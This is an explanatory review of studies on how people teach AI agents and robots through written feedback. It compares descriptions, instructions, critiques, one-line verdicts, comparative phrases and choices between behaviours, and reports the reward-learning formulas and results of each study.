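The researchers sorted the messages into evaluative feedback on how good the behaviour was, imperative feedback on what the learner should have done, and descriptive feedback on which features of the world are good or bad. The table shows messages from the study. The sentiment column gives the score, from −30 to 30, that a program later assigned to each message.

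| Form | Message | Objects it refers to | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluative | "Keep it up excellent" | Those the learner just collected | +17 |
| Evaluative | "Not a good move" | Those the learner just collected | −10 |
| Imperative | "Top left would have been better" | Those in the top left corner | +17 |
| Descriptive | "The light-blue squares are high valued" | Blue squares | +13 |
| Descriptive | "I think Yellow is bad" | Everything yellow | −16 |

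Evaluative feedback appeared in 63% of rounds, descriptive feedback in 34% and imperative feedback in 6%. The figures add up to more than 100% because some teachers used several forms in one round. They are approximate because the researchers labelled the messages with a classifier, which they had trained on 685 hand-labelled messages from pilot experiments. Its F1 score was 0.86, where 1 would mean no missed or wrong labels. Labelling errors matter most for the rarest form, so the true share of imperative feedback could be noticeably higher or lower than 6%.

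Teachers mainly wrote descriptions at first, then more praise as their learners improved. In the sixth round, learners scored poorly and teachers went back to describing. This suggests that teachers were responding to how well the learner was doing. If they had just been tired of writing explanations, they would have had no reason to start again. So a researcher who collects comments on an agent that already performs well will probably get many comments like "good job" and few that explain why.

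### Why few people gave directions

According to the researchers, imperatives were rare because the best route was harder to put into words than the features of a good object. To specify the route fully, a teacher had to name a corner and say which of the five objects to take. Picking out one of 124 possible collections takes about seven bits of information. Teachers who used imperatives simplified the task by naming only a corner.

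The timing probably discouraged directions too. Messages arrived after each round, and the next round had different objects in the corners. "Top left would have been better" helped only a learner who remembered what had been in the top left, while "pink squares are good" applied to every later round.

Neither reason applies when an agent has only a few options and can act on a direction immediately. Krening's maze agent was like this, as are the agents in *Teaching Embodied Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), which gives "You should go right to get closer to the target" as an example of useful feedback.

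The 6% therefore describes this game and shouldn't be taken as a general dislike of giving directions.

### From a message to a reward estimate

The simplest of the three programs, the literal learner, takes a message through four steps. It splits the message at punctuation marks and classifies each piece as evaluative, imperative or descriptive. It works out which objects the piece refers to, as in the table above. It then measures the sentiment with VADER, a program designed for the language of social media, and multiplies the result by 30. Finally, it looks for rewards that would explain the sentiment:

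sentiment = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f₉w₉ + noise

Here w₁ to w₉ are the unknown rewards for the nine kinds of object, and f₁ to f₉ are each kind's share of the objects the message refers to. The shares add up to 1, so every message carries equal weight.

Before the first message, the learner expects every reward to be 0, with a variance of 25. This amounts to being about 95% sure that each reward lies between −10 and 10. The noise has a variance of 0.5, so the learner treats sentiment as a fairly precise measurement. After one message, its estimate for each kind of object is

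wᵢ = 25 × fᵢ × sentiment / (25 × (f₁² + f₂² + … + f₉²) + 0.5)

Suppose a teacher writes "Pink squares are good" and its sentiment is 15. The whole message refers to pink squares, so their share is 1 and their estimated reward becomes 25 × 15 / 25.5 ≈ 14.7. The other estimates stay at 0.

Suppose the learner has collected three pink squares and two blue circles, and the teacher writes "good job", again with a sentiment of 15. The shares are 0.6 and 0.4, and the denominator is 25 × (0.36 + 0.16) + 0.5 = 13.5. The estimate for pink squares rises to 25 × 0.6 × 15 / 13.5 ≈ 16.7, and the estimate for blue circles rises to about 11.1. If pink squares are worth 9 points each and blue circles −2, the teacher was right to praise a score of 23, but the learner's estimate for blue circles is now positive when it should be negative.

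A later description can correct this. If the teacher adds "blue circles are bad", with a sentiment of −15, the estimate for blue circles falls to about −14.3. The estimate for pink squares jumps to about 32.7, because the learner now attributes the earlier praise to them alone. That is far above any real value in the game, but the learner only has to work out which objects to take and which corner is best.

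Both first messages had a sentiment of 15, so a program that kept only the sentiment could not have distinguished them. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) gives a similar example from chatbots, in which a comment that an answer is correct but redundant and a comment that it is compact but full of typos might both become a reward of 0.8.

### Two assumptions about how people write

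The second program, the pragmatic learner, works the same way but makes two extra assumptions. One is that a teacher who sends a message with no opinion in it, such as "top left" or "pink circles", is recommending those objects. VADER rates these messages as neutral, so the literal learner treats "pink circles" as evidence that pink circles are worth about 0. The pragmatic learner uses a sentiment of 15 instead.

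The other assumption is that teachers mention what matters. After each update, the pragmatic learner makes a second update with a sentiment of −30 for every kind of object the first one left out. A teacher who writes only "pink squares are good" therefore also lowers the learner's estimates for everything else.

This second rule should have the wrong effect when a teacher criticizes an object. After "I think Yellow is bad", the learner lowers its estimates for yellow objects, then uses an even more negative sentiment to lower its estimates for the others, although the teacher probably meant that the others were better. The problem may have had little effect in this game because teachers rarely described objects in negative terms.

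The third program was a small neural network that learned to predict rewards directly from the words of a message and the objects collected. The researchers trained it on 388 rounds of the original experiment, plus extra examples they made by swapping the colours and shapes in both the messages and the game.

### How the programs compared with people

The researchers tested the programs with 148 new teachers, recruited through the online service Prolific, and with replayed messages from the first experiment. The scores below are percentages of the highest possible score, averaged over ten rounds.

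| Learner | Live teachers | Score with live teachers | Score with replayed messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | 46 | 34.7 | 30.6 |
| Pragmatic | 47 | 42.8 | 38.2 |
| Neural network | 55 | 35.0 | 25.3 |
| Human | 104 | 44.3 | – |

Across both versions, the pragmatic learner beat the literal one by an estimated 7.8 points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 12.9). The programs received the same kind of feedback, so this gain came only from how they interpreted it. The literal learner and the network did not differ clearly. Live teaching had no significant overall advantage over replayed messages, but it did better in later rounds (p = 0.02), presumably because live teachers could address the mistakes the program was making.

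The pragmatic learner came within 1.5 points of the human learners, but the comparison is not a reliable test of who understood the messages better. Human learners saw their score after each round, while the programs did not. Somebody who collects three pink squares and sees a score of 27 can work out their value without reading anything. The researchers showed the score anyway because they found it kept people involved. But the programs always took the best collection according to their current beliefs, while people had to steer to the objects within eight seconds and remember earlier messages. Some human learners also ignored their teachers, who grew frustrated.

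Later systems rely less on hand-made word lists. The survey *Social Learning through Interactions with Other Agents* (2024) describes several in which language models update the reward function from comments. Sentiment alone can also teach a model a lot if there is enough of it. In *Retrospective Learning from Interactions*, Chen, Gul and colleagues (2024) had people describe abstract shapes for a model to select, and used a language model to label each of the model's actions as good or bad from what the person typed next. Over six rounds of training, each with about 330 games, the share of games that the model completed rose from 31% to 82%. That model was learning a skill from many people, whereas the learners in the collecting game had ten rounds to find out what one person valued.

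### Which messages taught the most

The researchers also tested each form of feedback separately. They randomly drew messages from the first experiment, along with the behaviour each message referred to, and measured the learner's score on 100 new levels after every update.

| Messages used | Literal learner | Pragmatic learner |
|---|---|---|
| All | 40.5 | 52.5 |
| Evaluative only | 38.7 | 50.4 |
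| Descriptive only | 40.6 | 58.2 |
| Imperative only | 16.7 | 31.7 |

The usefulness of descriptions depended heavily on the learner. They were the most useful form of feedback for the pragmatic learner, whose two assumptions added 17.6 points with descriptions, more than with any other form. For the literal learner, descriptions were barely better than praise and criticism.

Imperatives did worst with both programs. A program that reads "top left would have been better" credits all five objects in that corner, including any bad ones. The result is also based on only about 62 messages (6% of 1,040 rounds).

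The difference between 58.2 and 50.4 is not a reliable estimate of what text adds to a plain verdict. The program does reduce an evaluative message to little more than a verdict on the last round, but nobody in this study pressed a "good" or "bad" button. Teachers also chose when to use each form, and tended to write descriptions early on and praise later, so the messages differ in more than their form. A fair comparison would have to ask people for different kinds of feedback on the same behaviour.

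### Choosing between an instruction and a description

If the form of a message depends on what the learner will do next, changing the learner's plans should change what people say. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) tested this in *How to talk so AI will learn* with a game in which people guided tourists picking mushrooms. Green mushrooms were worth 2 points and blue ones −2, while spots added 1 and stripes took 1 away. Being red or solid did not affect a mushroom's value. Guides could see the first patch of three mushrooms a tourist would visit, but not later patches.

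The researchers predicted that a guide would choose the message with the highest average value over the whole trip:

average value = [value in this patch + (H − 1) × expected value in a later patch] / H

The horizon, H, is the number of patches the tourist will visit. Suppose the first patch has a spotted red mushroom worth 1 point, a striped red one worth −1 and a solid blue one worth −2. The instruction "take the spotted red one" earns 1 point here. A later patch contains that mushroom only a third of the time, and otherwise the tourist picks at random, so the instruction earns an average of 0.25 there. The description "green is worth 2" doesn't help in the first patch, where a random pick earns −0.67 on average, but it earns about 1.3 in each later patch. The instruction is therefore better for a tourist visiting one patch, but over four patches the description earns more, about 3.2 points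 against 1.75.

The researchers recruited 119 people and kept the 99 who passed checks of their understanding and attention. Each person advised 28 tourists visiting one, two or four patches, which produced 2,772 messages. People preferred instructions for tourists visiting one patch and descriptions for the others, and nearly everyone used both. This supports the explanation that imperatives were missing from the collecting game because every learner had new layouts ahead. However, people picked their messages from menus, so they could not write messages like "good job", the most common kind in the earlier study.

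Sumers and colleagues then compared ways of interpreting the messages. A listener that took each message literally earned an average of 0.79 points per later patch. Another listener, which considered what rewards and horizon would have led a helpful guide to choose that message, earned 0.94. A tourist with perfect knowledge of the rewards would average 1.75, so either listener earned about half of that after a single message.

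All of the gain came from instructions. An instruction such as "take the spotted red one" gives information about spots and about the alternatives, and inferring this information added an average of 0.42 points. For descriptions, the same reasoning lost 0.07 points. The listener treated descriptions as likely exaggerations, because claiming that spots were worth 2 would have steered tourists more firmly than giving the true value of 1. But the guides regularly told the truth, so a listener that took descriptions at face value would probably have done better.

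The messages also helped an agent that kept learning from its own experience. After 25 choices, an agent that received no message was 12.1 points behind one that always chose the best mushroom. An agent that took the message literally was 10.2 points behind, and agents that reasoned about the guide were between 9.4 and 9.8 points behind.

### When words beat examples

Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Show or tell?*, added a condition to the collecting game in which teachers could not use words. Some teachers wrote messages, and others demonstrated by playing the level while the learner watched. The learners were people, so the results show what a capable learner can get from each channel, without the errors of a program.

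In the first experiment, 416 people completed the game in pairs. Objects were worth 1 or −1, and the rule for telling them apart had three levels of difficulty. At the easiest level, only one feature, such as colour, mattered. Harder rules combined features, and one teacher explained such a rule by recommending "filled pink shapes and hollow blue shapes". At the end, learners had to give the value of each of the eight kinds of object.

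Learners who had read messages answered more accurately than those who had watched demonstrations (p < 0.0001), and the difference was larger for harder rules (p < 0.001). In the researchers' fitted model, the odds of a correct answer were about 1.2 times as high with messages as with demonstrations for the easiest rule, and 3.6 times as high for the hardest. Learners who had watched demonstrations tended to settle on a rule that was too simple.

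A second experiment, with 568 people, showed that the advantage of written teaching depended on the teacher seeing the objects' features. Half of the conditions hid the shapes, colours and fills from the teacher, who could see only where the good and bad objects were. Written teaching became much worse, while demonstrations worked about as well as before. Teachers who could not see the features had to write things like "top left the top 2 are negative". They wrote more than the other teachers, but their learners understood less. With the easiest rule, these teachers and their learners scored lower than pairs using demonstrations.

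Like a demonstration, a choice between two trajectories gives the learner examples and leaves it to find the rule. Choices may therefore share demonstrations' difficulty with complicated rules, although neither experiment tested choices. Written comments have a different weakness, because a teacher can describe what makes an object good only in terms of features that both the teacher and the learner can see. This matters for any agent that perceives the world through its own sensors.

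## Written critiques, one-line verdicts and choices compared on one task

Few researchers have collected both written comments and choices on the same task. In January 2026, Martín-Urcelay and colleagues published an experiment in which 26 people taught an agent to cross a simulated house, using written critiques, one-line verdicts or choices between two routes. Agents learned most from critiques when the researchers had told people how to write them, but without that advice critiques did no better than choices.

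### A route that only the person can see

The house is a grid of 5 by 10 squares. The agent takes ten steps, each either right or up, and stays where it is if a step would take it off the grid. The person sees a grey path from a yellow circle to a yellow star, with the agent's latest route drawn over it in blue. The agent has no information about the path or the star, but it has the positions of four household objects, such as a sofa or a toaster. The researchers placed these objects on the grid at random to give people something to refer to.

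A run lasted four rounds. In each round the person gave one piece of feedback and the agent updated its reward model. People worked under four conditions:

- **Free critique.** They wrote whatever they thought would correct the agent's course. The guidelines gave one example, "Do not go below the sofa. The end was very good", so even these people had a hint.
- **Critique with instructions.** They did the same, after reading a list of what the agent could and could not use.
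- **Verdict.** They typed a phrase such as "it is horrible" or "amazing". A program scored its sentiment, as in the object-collecting game, and applied the score to every square on the route.
- **Choice.** They saw a blue route and a red one and picked the better.

The researchers also simulated two kinds of perfect reward. The first indicated whether each square the agent visited was on the path. The second was a single score for the whole route, equal to the number of steps that matched the path, similar to an accurate rating out of ten from a person.

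Each person worked under two conditions in random order. In one they gave one of the two kinds of critique, and in the other they gave either verdicts or choices. They stopped after eight rooms or 30 minutes, whichever came first. Together they completed 193 runs and gave 772 pieces of feedback.

### From a sentence to labelled squares

GPT-4o, a language model released in 2024, translated the critiques. For each critique, the researchers gave the model the person's words, the squares the agent had visited, and the names and positions of the four objects. They also included worked examples and told the model to first decide what kind of comment it was reading. For example, "To the left of the lamp is good" might praise a step the agent has taken or recommend one for next time. The model then returned a list of squares, each marked 1 for "on the path" or 0 for "off the path". The researchers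 named the squares as on a chessboard because older models often confused columns with rows when given coordinates such as (2, 3).

One participant wrote that steps 1 and 2 were correct and added "Go above the clock and then through the toilet". The square above the clock in that room was b3. If we assume that the first two steps led to a2 and a3 and that the toilet was at c4, the critique yields four positive labels, for a2, a3, b3 and c4.

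For every square, the agent keeps an estimate of how likely it is to be on the path:

estimate = (0.5 + number of positive labels) / (1 + number of labels)

Each square's estimate starts at 0.5. One positive label raises it to 0.75, and one negative label lowers it to 0.25. The agent then takes the ten-step route with the highest total, which will probably run through all four labelled squares. The critique doesn't specify whether to go from b3 to c4 through b4 or c3, so the agent has to guess.

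In one of the more surprising results, agents that received instructed critiques had cut their error by 42% after a single round and were ahead of agents that received the true reward for each visited square. The researchers' explanation is that critiques can cover squares the agent has not visited. If the agent's last route missed b3 and c4, even perfect rewards for the visited squares would have given it no information about those two, but the critique recommends them.

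A choice produced much cruder labels. The program marked every square that only the chosen route visited as good, and every square that only the rejected route visited as bad. For example, the blue and red routes might share five squares and each have five of their own. If three of blue's own squares are on the path but only one of red's is, the person correctly picks blue. Three of the five "good" labels are then right and so are four of the five "bad" ones, so the labels are 70% accurate even though the person made no mistake. The Bradley–Terry formula avoids this problem because it treats a choice as evidence about the two routes' totals, not about each square.

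### What people wrote, and the advice that followed

People without instructions often wrote comments that the language model could not interpret. Some comments referred to the hidden path and the star, and others to earlier attempts ("Retract to your first attempt") or to movements ("go up more on the right").

The study's design encouraged these apparent mistakes by the writers. The guidelines described the task as going from a circle to a star along a grey path, without mentioning that the agent lacked this information. Comparisons with earlier attempts failed because the model received only the latest route. It might have understood them if the prompt had contained all the routes. Movements were a problem because the reward model rates squares, not actions. However, "up, up, right, up" identifies four squares exactly when the starting point is known, so a different interpreter could have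 used it. The advice agent that Krening and Feigh tested in 2018 used only directions of this kind. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues expect that a suitable prompt would let their method handle "go up 5 steps".

The instructions told people to avoid all three kinds of message by treating each route separately, not mentioning the path, circle or star, and not describing movements. The researchers recommended identifying a step by its number or a place by its position relative to the furniture, and saying which places were good or bad.

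Critiques averaged 17.5 words without the instructions and 17.3 with them, but the model could use more of what people wrote when they had read the instructions.

Advice of this kind can have a drawback. In a preliminary study reported in *Balancing Shared Autonomy with Human-Robot Communication* (2018), researchers briefly explained to people how a robot plans its arm movements, without telling them how to phrase anything. Participants switched to long, explicit plans, which were easier for the robot but less natural and more cumbersome for the people. Messages in the grid study didn't get longer, but its researchers report no questionnaire that would show whether participants found the rules tiresome.

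Other researchers now routinely give such advice. *AutoLibra* (2025), a method that turns comments on agents into measures for evaluating them, told its annotators to say which aspects of the behaviour were good or bad and to avoid general remarks about how well the agent had done. All of the annotators received this advice, so the data can't show what it changed. The grid experiment is more informative because the researchers randomly assigned people to the two kinds of critique.

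### What the agents learned

The strictest measure was whether the agent's route matched the path exactly after four rounds.

| Feedback | Source | Runs | Exact path learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critique with instructions | People | 51 | 25.5% |
| Free critique | People | 45 | 0% |
| Choice | People | 56 | 0% |
| Verdict | People | 41 | 0% |
| True reward for each square | Simulation | 50 | 25.0% |
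| True total for the whole route | Simulation | 50 | 0% |

The 25.5% stands for 13 runs. (A quarter of 50 simulated runs would be twelve and a half, so one of those two figures must be approximate.)

A less strict measure was the number of steps on which the agent left the path. On this measure, instructed critiques beat free critiques (p = 0.0009), choices (p = 0.0024) and verdicts (p < 0.0001), and they reduced the error to about a third of its starting value. The true reward for each square did better than instructed critiques, but not significantly (p = 0.18). Free critiques and choices did not differ significantly (p = 0.55), but that doesn't show they are equally good.

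An earlier test seemed more favourable to unrestricted text. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Text Feedback*, Martin-Urcelay, Krause and Ramponi (2024) tried the method with volunteer PhD students, who completed 18 runs with critiques, 14 with verdicts and 14 with choices. Error fell faster with critiques than with either alternative. The workshop paper mentions no special instructions and reports no significance tests. The PhD students may have guessed what a language model could use, or the small number of runs may have made the method look better than it is.

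The 2026 comparison of instructed critiques with choices is also uneven, because only the critics received advice. Choosers saw an example and were asked which route was better. In the delivery-van experiments, training people to choose by a particular rule sometimes changed their choices a lot, so choosers might have benefited from advice too.

### Four choices could hardly have found the path

Nobody's choices led an agent to the exact path, but four choices were unlikely to be enough. An agent that starts in a corner and never pushes against the edge has 385 possible routes. Four choices have 2⁴ = 16 possible sets of answers, so they can lead a learning program to at most 16 final routes. If every route were equally likely to be the hidden path, a perfect chooser working with a perfect learning program would succeed at most 16 times in 385, or about 4%. That would be about two successes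 in 56 runs, so finding none is very weak evidence about how well people chose.

The exact-match figures therefore reflect how much information each kind of feedback can convey in four rounds. The number of wrong steps is a fairer measure, because an agent can improve on it without identifying the whole path. By that measure, instructed critiques still beat choices, but by less than the exact-match figures of 25.5% and 0% suggest.

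Scores from 0 to 10 would have avoided this limit, because four of them have 11⁴ = 14,641 possible combinations, more than enough in principle to single out one of 385 routes. Yet the simulated agents that received perfect totals never found the path. The likely reason is their learning rule, which spread each total evenly over the route and so never separated the good squares from the bad. A program that compared the totals of overlapping routes could have told them apart. If one route scores 6 and another that differs only in its last square scores 5, the first route's last square must be the one on the path.

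Verdicts did significantly worse than these perfect totals (p < 0.0001), although the program spread both evenly over the route. Some of the gap comes from describing a route with words like "horrible", which don't distinguish two correct steps from four, and some may come from the sentiment program.

### Accurate labels and useful ones

With instructions, 70.6% of the labels derived from critiques were correct, compared with 63.7% of those derived from choices. The researchers say that instructions raised the accuracy of critique labels by 19.1%. Accuracy without instructions was therefore 51.5% if they mean percentage points, as they do when they compare critiques with choices, or 59.3% if they mean a relative increase.

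Either way, free critiques gave less accurate labels than choices did, but the agents learned about equally well from both. Accuracy is a poor guide to usefulness here because most of the grid is off the path. A ten-step path covers at most 11 of the 50 squares, including the start, so a program that labelled every square bad would be right at least 78% of the time without showing the agent where to go. A correct label for an unvisited square on the path helps the agent far more than another correct "bad". The researchers also describe many of the labels from choices as redundant or barely informative.

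The balance between good and bad labels also differed. Instructed critiques produced 1.25 positive labels for every negative one, making them the only human condition with a positive majority. Choices were very unlikely to produce one, because both routes have ten steps and the program marks about as many squares bad as good. Verdicts were mostly negative, and only 35.4% of the squares they marked as good were on the path.

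Players in Sophie's Kitchen, by contrast, gave mostly positive rewards. The studies are too different to say why, but people in the grid experiment could see the right answer next to the agent's wrong one and had to judge ten steps at once. Criticism can also produce positive labels. "Go above the clock" gives a positive label to a square the agent failed to visit, so a critic can be dissatisfied with the whole route and still supply mostly positive labels.

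### Do two critics say the same thing?

The researchers compared the sets of labels that different people's critiques produced in the same eight rooms. The average Jaccard similarity was 0.10 for free critiques and 0.22 for instructed ones. If two critiques each produce ten labels, those averages correspond to about two shared labels for free critiques and between three and four for instructed ones.

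People's labels can overlap very little even when they don't disagree. If one person says the start was right and another says the end was wrong, both can be correct, but their labels won't overlap. In later rounds, people also see different routes, because each person's feedback changes what the agent does. The paper doesn't state whether the comparison covers only the first round, when everybody saw the same route.

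The figures also mix differences between people with the interpreter's errors. If two people both wrote "go round the sofa on the left", GPT-4o might mark the correct square for one and the sofa itself for the other, which would lower the similarity even though the people agreed.

A second analysis helps separate the two. The researchers gave the same critiques to five language models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and o1, and counted how many of them produced each label. Since every model read the same words, the people who wrote the critiques could not have caused the differences between the models' labels.

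| Labels that the models produced | Free critiques | Critiques with instructions |
|---|---|---|
| From all five models | 10.3% | 20.4% |
| From at least three | 48.5% | 73.3% |
| From only one | 30.1% | 13.5% |

These shares suggest that the Jaccard similarity between two models reading the same person's critique was roughly 0.2 to 0.5 for free critiques and 0.3 to 0.6 for instructed ones. The exact values depend on how the researchers counted duplicates and how the middle group divides between three models and four. Both ranges are above the figures for two people's critiques read by one model (0.10 and 0.22). The interpreting model was therefore a large source of disagreement, but people's critiques seem to have differed in content too.

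Clearer writing could also explain part of the rise from 0.10 to 0.22. If instructed critiques are easier to interpret, GPT-4o will make fewer errors when labeling them, and the labels for different people's critiques will overlap more even if the people agree no more than before. The researchers could have tested this by having human readers mark the squares that each critique referred to. Running GPT-4o twice on the same critique would also have helped, because a language model can give different answers to the same prompt. The button-pressing robot study measured how often people repeated their own scores, but nobody in the grid experiment deliberately critiqued the same route twice, so the consistency of each person's critiques is unknown.

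### Better interpreters and clearer writers

Labels that all five models produced were correct 84% of the time, compared with 43% for labels that only one model produced. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues suggest keeping only the labels that a majority of models produce, but they did not train an agent on labels filtered this way. This filter would remove many errors, along with about half of the labels from free critiques and a quarter of those from instructed ones, including some correct labels. It would also keep some errors that the models share, since 16% of the labels all five produced were wrong.

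The researchers replayed the recorded critiques with other interpreters, which shows how much a better model can make up for unclear writing. The weakest interpreter, GPT-3.5, left agents an average of 6.7 steps off the path with free critiques and 4.7 with instructed ones. The best, a reasoning model called Sonar, reduced this to 4.5 and 2.3. In this task, giving the writers a few lines of advice helped about as much as replacing the worst interpreter with the best one, and the two gains added together.

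GPT-4.5 had the highest share of exact matches with free critiques, at 8.8%, and the reasoning version of Sonar had the highest with instructed critiques, at 31.4%. Replaying critiques puts a new interpreter at a slight disadvantage, because people wrote the later critiques in response to routes based on GPT-4o's interpretations and could not correct the new model's mistakes.

All of these models are old by late-2026 standards, and newer ones would probably interpret some of the messages better, but they still could not locate a grey path that is missing from the prompt. Newer models also still disagree with each other. In *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (2026), three recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, labelled passages from records of software agents at work. They gave identical labels to 330 of the 523 passages that all three had picked out (63%), a figure that leaves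 out any disagreement about where a passage begins. The comparison is loose because these models were classifying behaviour, not interpreting critiques.

### One researcher teaches a robot arm and a cube

Martín-Urcelay and colleagues also compared text with choices on two harder tasks, and text worked clearly better on both. But the feedback came from one of the researchers, not from ordinary participants.

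In the first task, a simulated arm with two joints had to bring its fingertip to a target. The researcher watched videos marked with a frame counter and coloured circles, and typed comments about frames or places. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Text Feedback (RLHTF)*, a poster about the project by Martin-Urcelay, Krause and Ramponi, gives the example "Go to the left of the blue point". The language model turned this comment into a positive label for a fingertip position and left the angle of the arm blank. The program filled such gaps with values drawn at random from the recorded movement, so some labels contained details that the researcher had not specified.

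After ten comments, the agent's reward had risen by 40%. With ten choices, the agent at first kept its arm fully bent, and it would have needed many more comparisons to approach the target. This experiment tests choices better than the grid did in one respect, because the program picked the pairs on which its three reward models disagreed most. The researchers repeated the experiment with only three target positions.

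In the second task, the agent turned the layers of a Rubik's cube to make an orange X on the front face. Ten comments were enough for it to learn this, while ten choices brought no meaningful improvement. An agent given the true reward got stuck with three of the five squares orange.

Ten choices could not have given the agent enough information to identify the pattern. Even if it already knew that only the five diagonal squares mattered, those squares could be coloured in 6⁵ = 7,776 ways. Identifying the right one takes about 13 bits, and ten choices supply at most 10 bits.

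The paper prints all ten comments, which differ from the critiques from the grid. They run from about 30 to 70 words, and each states the goal, usually as five orange squares in the shape of an X. The researchers argue elsewhere in the paper that people often find it easier to criticise a result than to describe what they want, but on the cube the evaluator described the goal all ten times. The test therefore gives little evidence about criticism. It shows that a stated goal teaches an agent more than ten choices do, which was already fairly obvious.

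The comments do show one advantage of a human teacher over a fixed reward. Early on, the researcher said that three orange squares in the right places would be good. Once the agent managed that, the researcher said the pattern needed two more. Changing the standard may have kept the agent from getting stuck.

In a further test, the agent had to make an Italian flag. It earned nearly twice as much reward with five comments as with five choices, but its reward stopped at 6.67 out of a possible 7.88. The researchers suspect that the result looked good enough for the evaluator to stop asking for more.

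Someone who built the system knows what the language model can interpret, so these results show what text can achieve in expert hands.

### Who took part, and how long it took

Most of the 26 participants were university students. The table of birthplaces covers only 21 of them, including 11 from Asia and 6 from North America. People who write less easily, or who have to write in a second language, might do worse with critiques and just as well with choices. A later study, *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), has a similar limitation, because its 12 participants came from a university pool. They typed corrections to a robot, which updated its learned reward after each one. They too worked towards an assigned preference, such as keeping coffee away from electronics. The robot had learned the preference by the end of the session, while the rival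 methods got worse as they accumulated irrelevant features. So typed corrections from people other than the system's builders can work outside a grid, at least with university participants.

The significance tests in the grid experiment treat every run as independent, but each person contributed roughly four runs per condition. Someone who writes clearly in one room will probably write clearly in the next. If runs by the same person had a correlation of 0.5, the p-value would rise from 0.002 to about 0.05 for instructed critiques against choices, and from 0.001 to about 0.03 for instructed against free critiques. The researchers don't report results for each person, so the true correlation is unknown. Only about 13 people could have written the instructed critiques, and three or four of them could have produced most of the 13 perfect runs.

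No person in the experiment gave a numerical score. The closest were the one-line verdicts, which a program turned into numbers, and the perfect totals came from a simulation. The experiment therefore can't show whether people's scores would have taught the agent more or less than their critiques. It also didn't test a rating for each step, which would have matched the detail of a critique.

The researchers compared the channels by number of interactions and did not report how much longer a critique took than a choice. The only times in the paper are the 30-minute limit and the payment of $10 for about half an hour. If everybody used the full half hour, the 772 pieces of feedback took about a minute each on average across all three channels. In *AutoLibra*, annotators needed less than five minutes to read and comment on each record of an agent's work, but those records were text, and five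 of the project's researchers did much of the annotation.

Typing a 17-word critique at 40 words a minute takes about 26 seconds, not counting time to think. If a critique took 40 seconds in total and a choice took ten, a person could make 16 choices in the time needed for four critiques. Sixteen choices can provide up to 16 bits of information, and identifying one of the 385 routes takes fewer than nine bits. An experiment that gave everyone the same amount of time could therefore have produced a much closer result.

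## Short comparative phrases against choices in teaching a robot

The grid experiment measured how much an agent learned per round, but not how long each piece of feedback took. In *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (2024), researchers timed people as they taught a robot arm either with short phrases such as "move faster" or by choosing between two movements. People answered slightly faster with phrases, even counting the typing, and rated that method more highly. The journal version, *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback* (Hirota, Yang and colleagues, 2025), added an experiment with ten new people.

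### Turning a phrase into a direction

Before anyone taught the robot, the researchers had to connect phrases with movements. They collected pairs of recorded movements and matched each pair with a phrase that described how the second differed from the first. "Move faster" fitted any pair in which the second movement was faster, whether or not anyone wanted the robot to speed up.

A neural network then turned each movement into a list of numbers, which works like a position on a map. A language model called T5 turned each phrase into an arrow on the same map. Training adjusted both so that the arrow pointed from the first movement towards the second:

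P(phrase fits the change from A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−ψ · (φB − φA)))

Here φA and φB are the positions of the movements and ψ is the arrow. The dot means to multiply matching numbers and add the results. On a simplified map with one axis for distance from the pan and one for speed, movement A might be at (0.2, 0.6) and B at (0.7, 0.5). If "move farther from the pan" is the arrow (1, 0), the formula gives it a 62% chance of fitting the change from A to B. "Move faster", the arrow (0, 1), gets a 48% chance.

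In two simulated tasks, the arrows pointed the right way for 85% and 83% of new examples, compared with 50% for guessing.

### How a phrase changes the reward model

When a person comments on a movement, the program adds the phrase's arrow to the movement's position to get an imaginary, improved movement. It then treats the comment as if the person had chosen this improved movement over the one they saw and over the movements that other phrases would have produced. It uses the Bradley–Terry formula for both kinds of choice.

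If the reward model gives 1 point per unit of distance from the pan and 1 per unit of speed, following the phrase "move farther from the pan" by one unit adds 1 point. The formula then gives a 73% chance that a person prefers the improved movement to the original. Following "move faster" by one unit would also add 1 point, so the formula gives only a 50% chance that they prefer more distance to more speed. Raising the value of distance to 2 and lowering that of speed to 0.5 raises these chances to 88% and 82%. The second comparison relies on the same assumption as the pragmatic learner in the object-collecting game, that people mention what matters most.

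With fixed values per unit, as in this example, the movement that the person watched makes no difference because its own reward cancels out. If someone wants a medium speed and says "faster" to a slow movement and "slower" to a fast one, those two comments would also cancel out. The researchers' reward model was a neural network, which can in principle learn that the best speed lies in between.

### Ten people, a spoon and a pan

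The real robot had to take a spoon off a wall hook without passing over a pan on the stove. Participants could also adjust its speed to their taste. The researchers trained the map on movements that varied in speed, distance from the pan and success in picking up the spoon. They used 496 sentences, many written by GPT-3.5, and kept 32 other recorded movements for the user studies.

On average, the ten participants were 24 years old and rated their experience of machine learning at 4.1 out of 5, so they were not typical robot owners.

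In the first study, participants corrected one poor movement with up to ten phrases, stopping earlier if they were satisfied. After each phrase, the program picked the recorded movement that best matched the requested change. Participants' ratings were consistently positive, but some were satisfied much sooner than others. The researchers suspect that the 32 recordings did not include the movements some people wanted. This study did not compare phrases with choices.

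The same people then taught a reward model with 20 phrases and with 20 choices. Five began with phrases and five with choices. The program selected movements at random, showing one for each phrase and two for each choice. After every five answers, it showed the movement that its reward model ranked highest, and people rated that movement from 1 to 5. Ratings over the whole session were significantly higher with phrases than with choices (p < 0.05).

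All ten people had practised with phrases in the first study, which Hirota and colleagues acknowledge may have affected the second. The instructions also gave an example phrase for each of the three features, which probably helped people write phrases the robot could use, just as instructions helped the critics in the grid experiment.

A phrase also had more possible meanings than a choice. Three features and two directions make six kinds of phrase. If the program distinguishes only those six, a phrase carries at most 2.6 bits of information, compared with one bit for a choice.

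### What the 23.9% and 11.3% measure

The reported 23.9% higher subjective score comes from a questionnaire at the end of the second study. People answered questions on five-point scales about how quickly the robot adapted, whether they noticed it learning, and how its learning affected their experience and their trust. The researchers averaged each method's scores across all the attributes and compared the two averages. For example, an increase from 3.0 to about 3.7 would be 23.9%. The figure therefore describes people's impressions of the robot's learning, not how well it performed the task.

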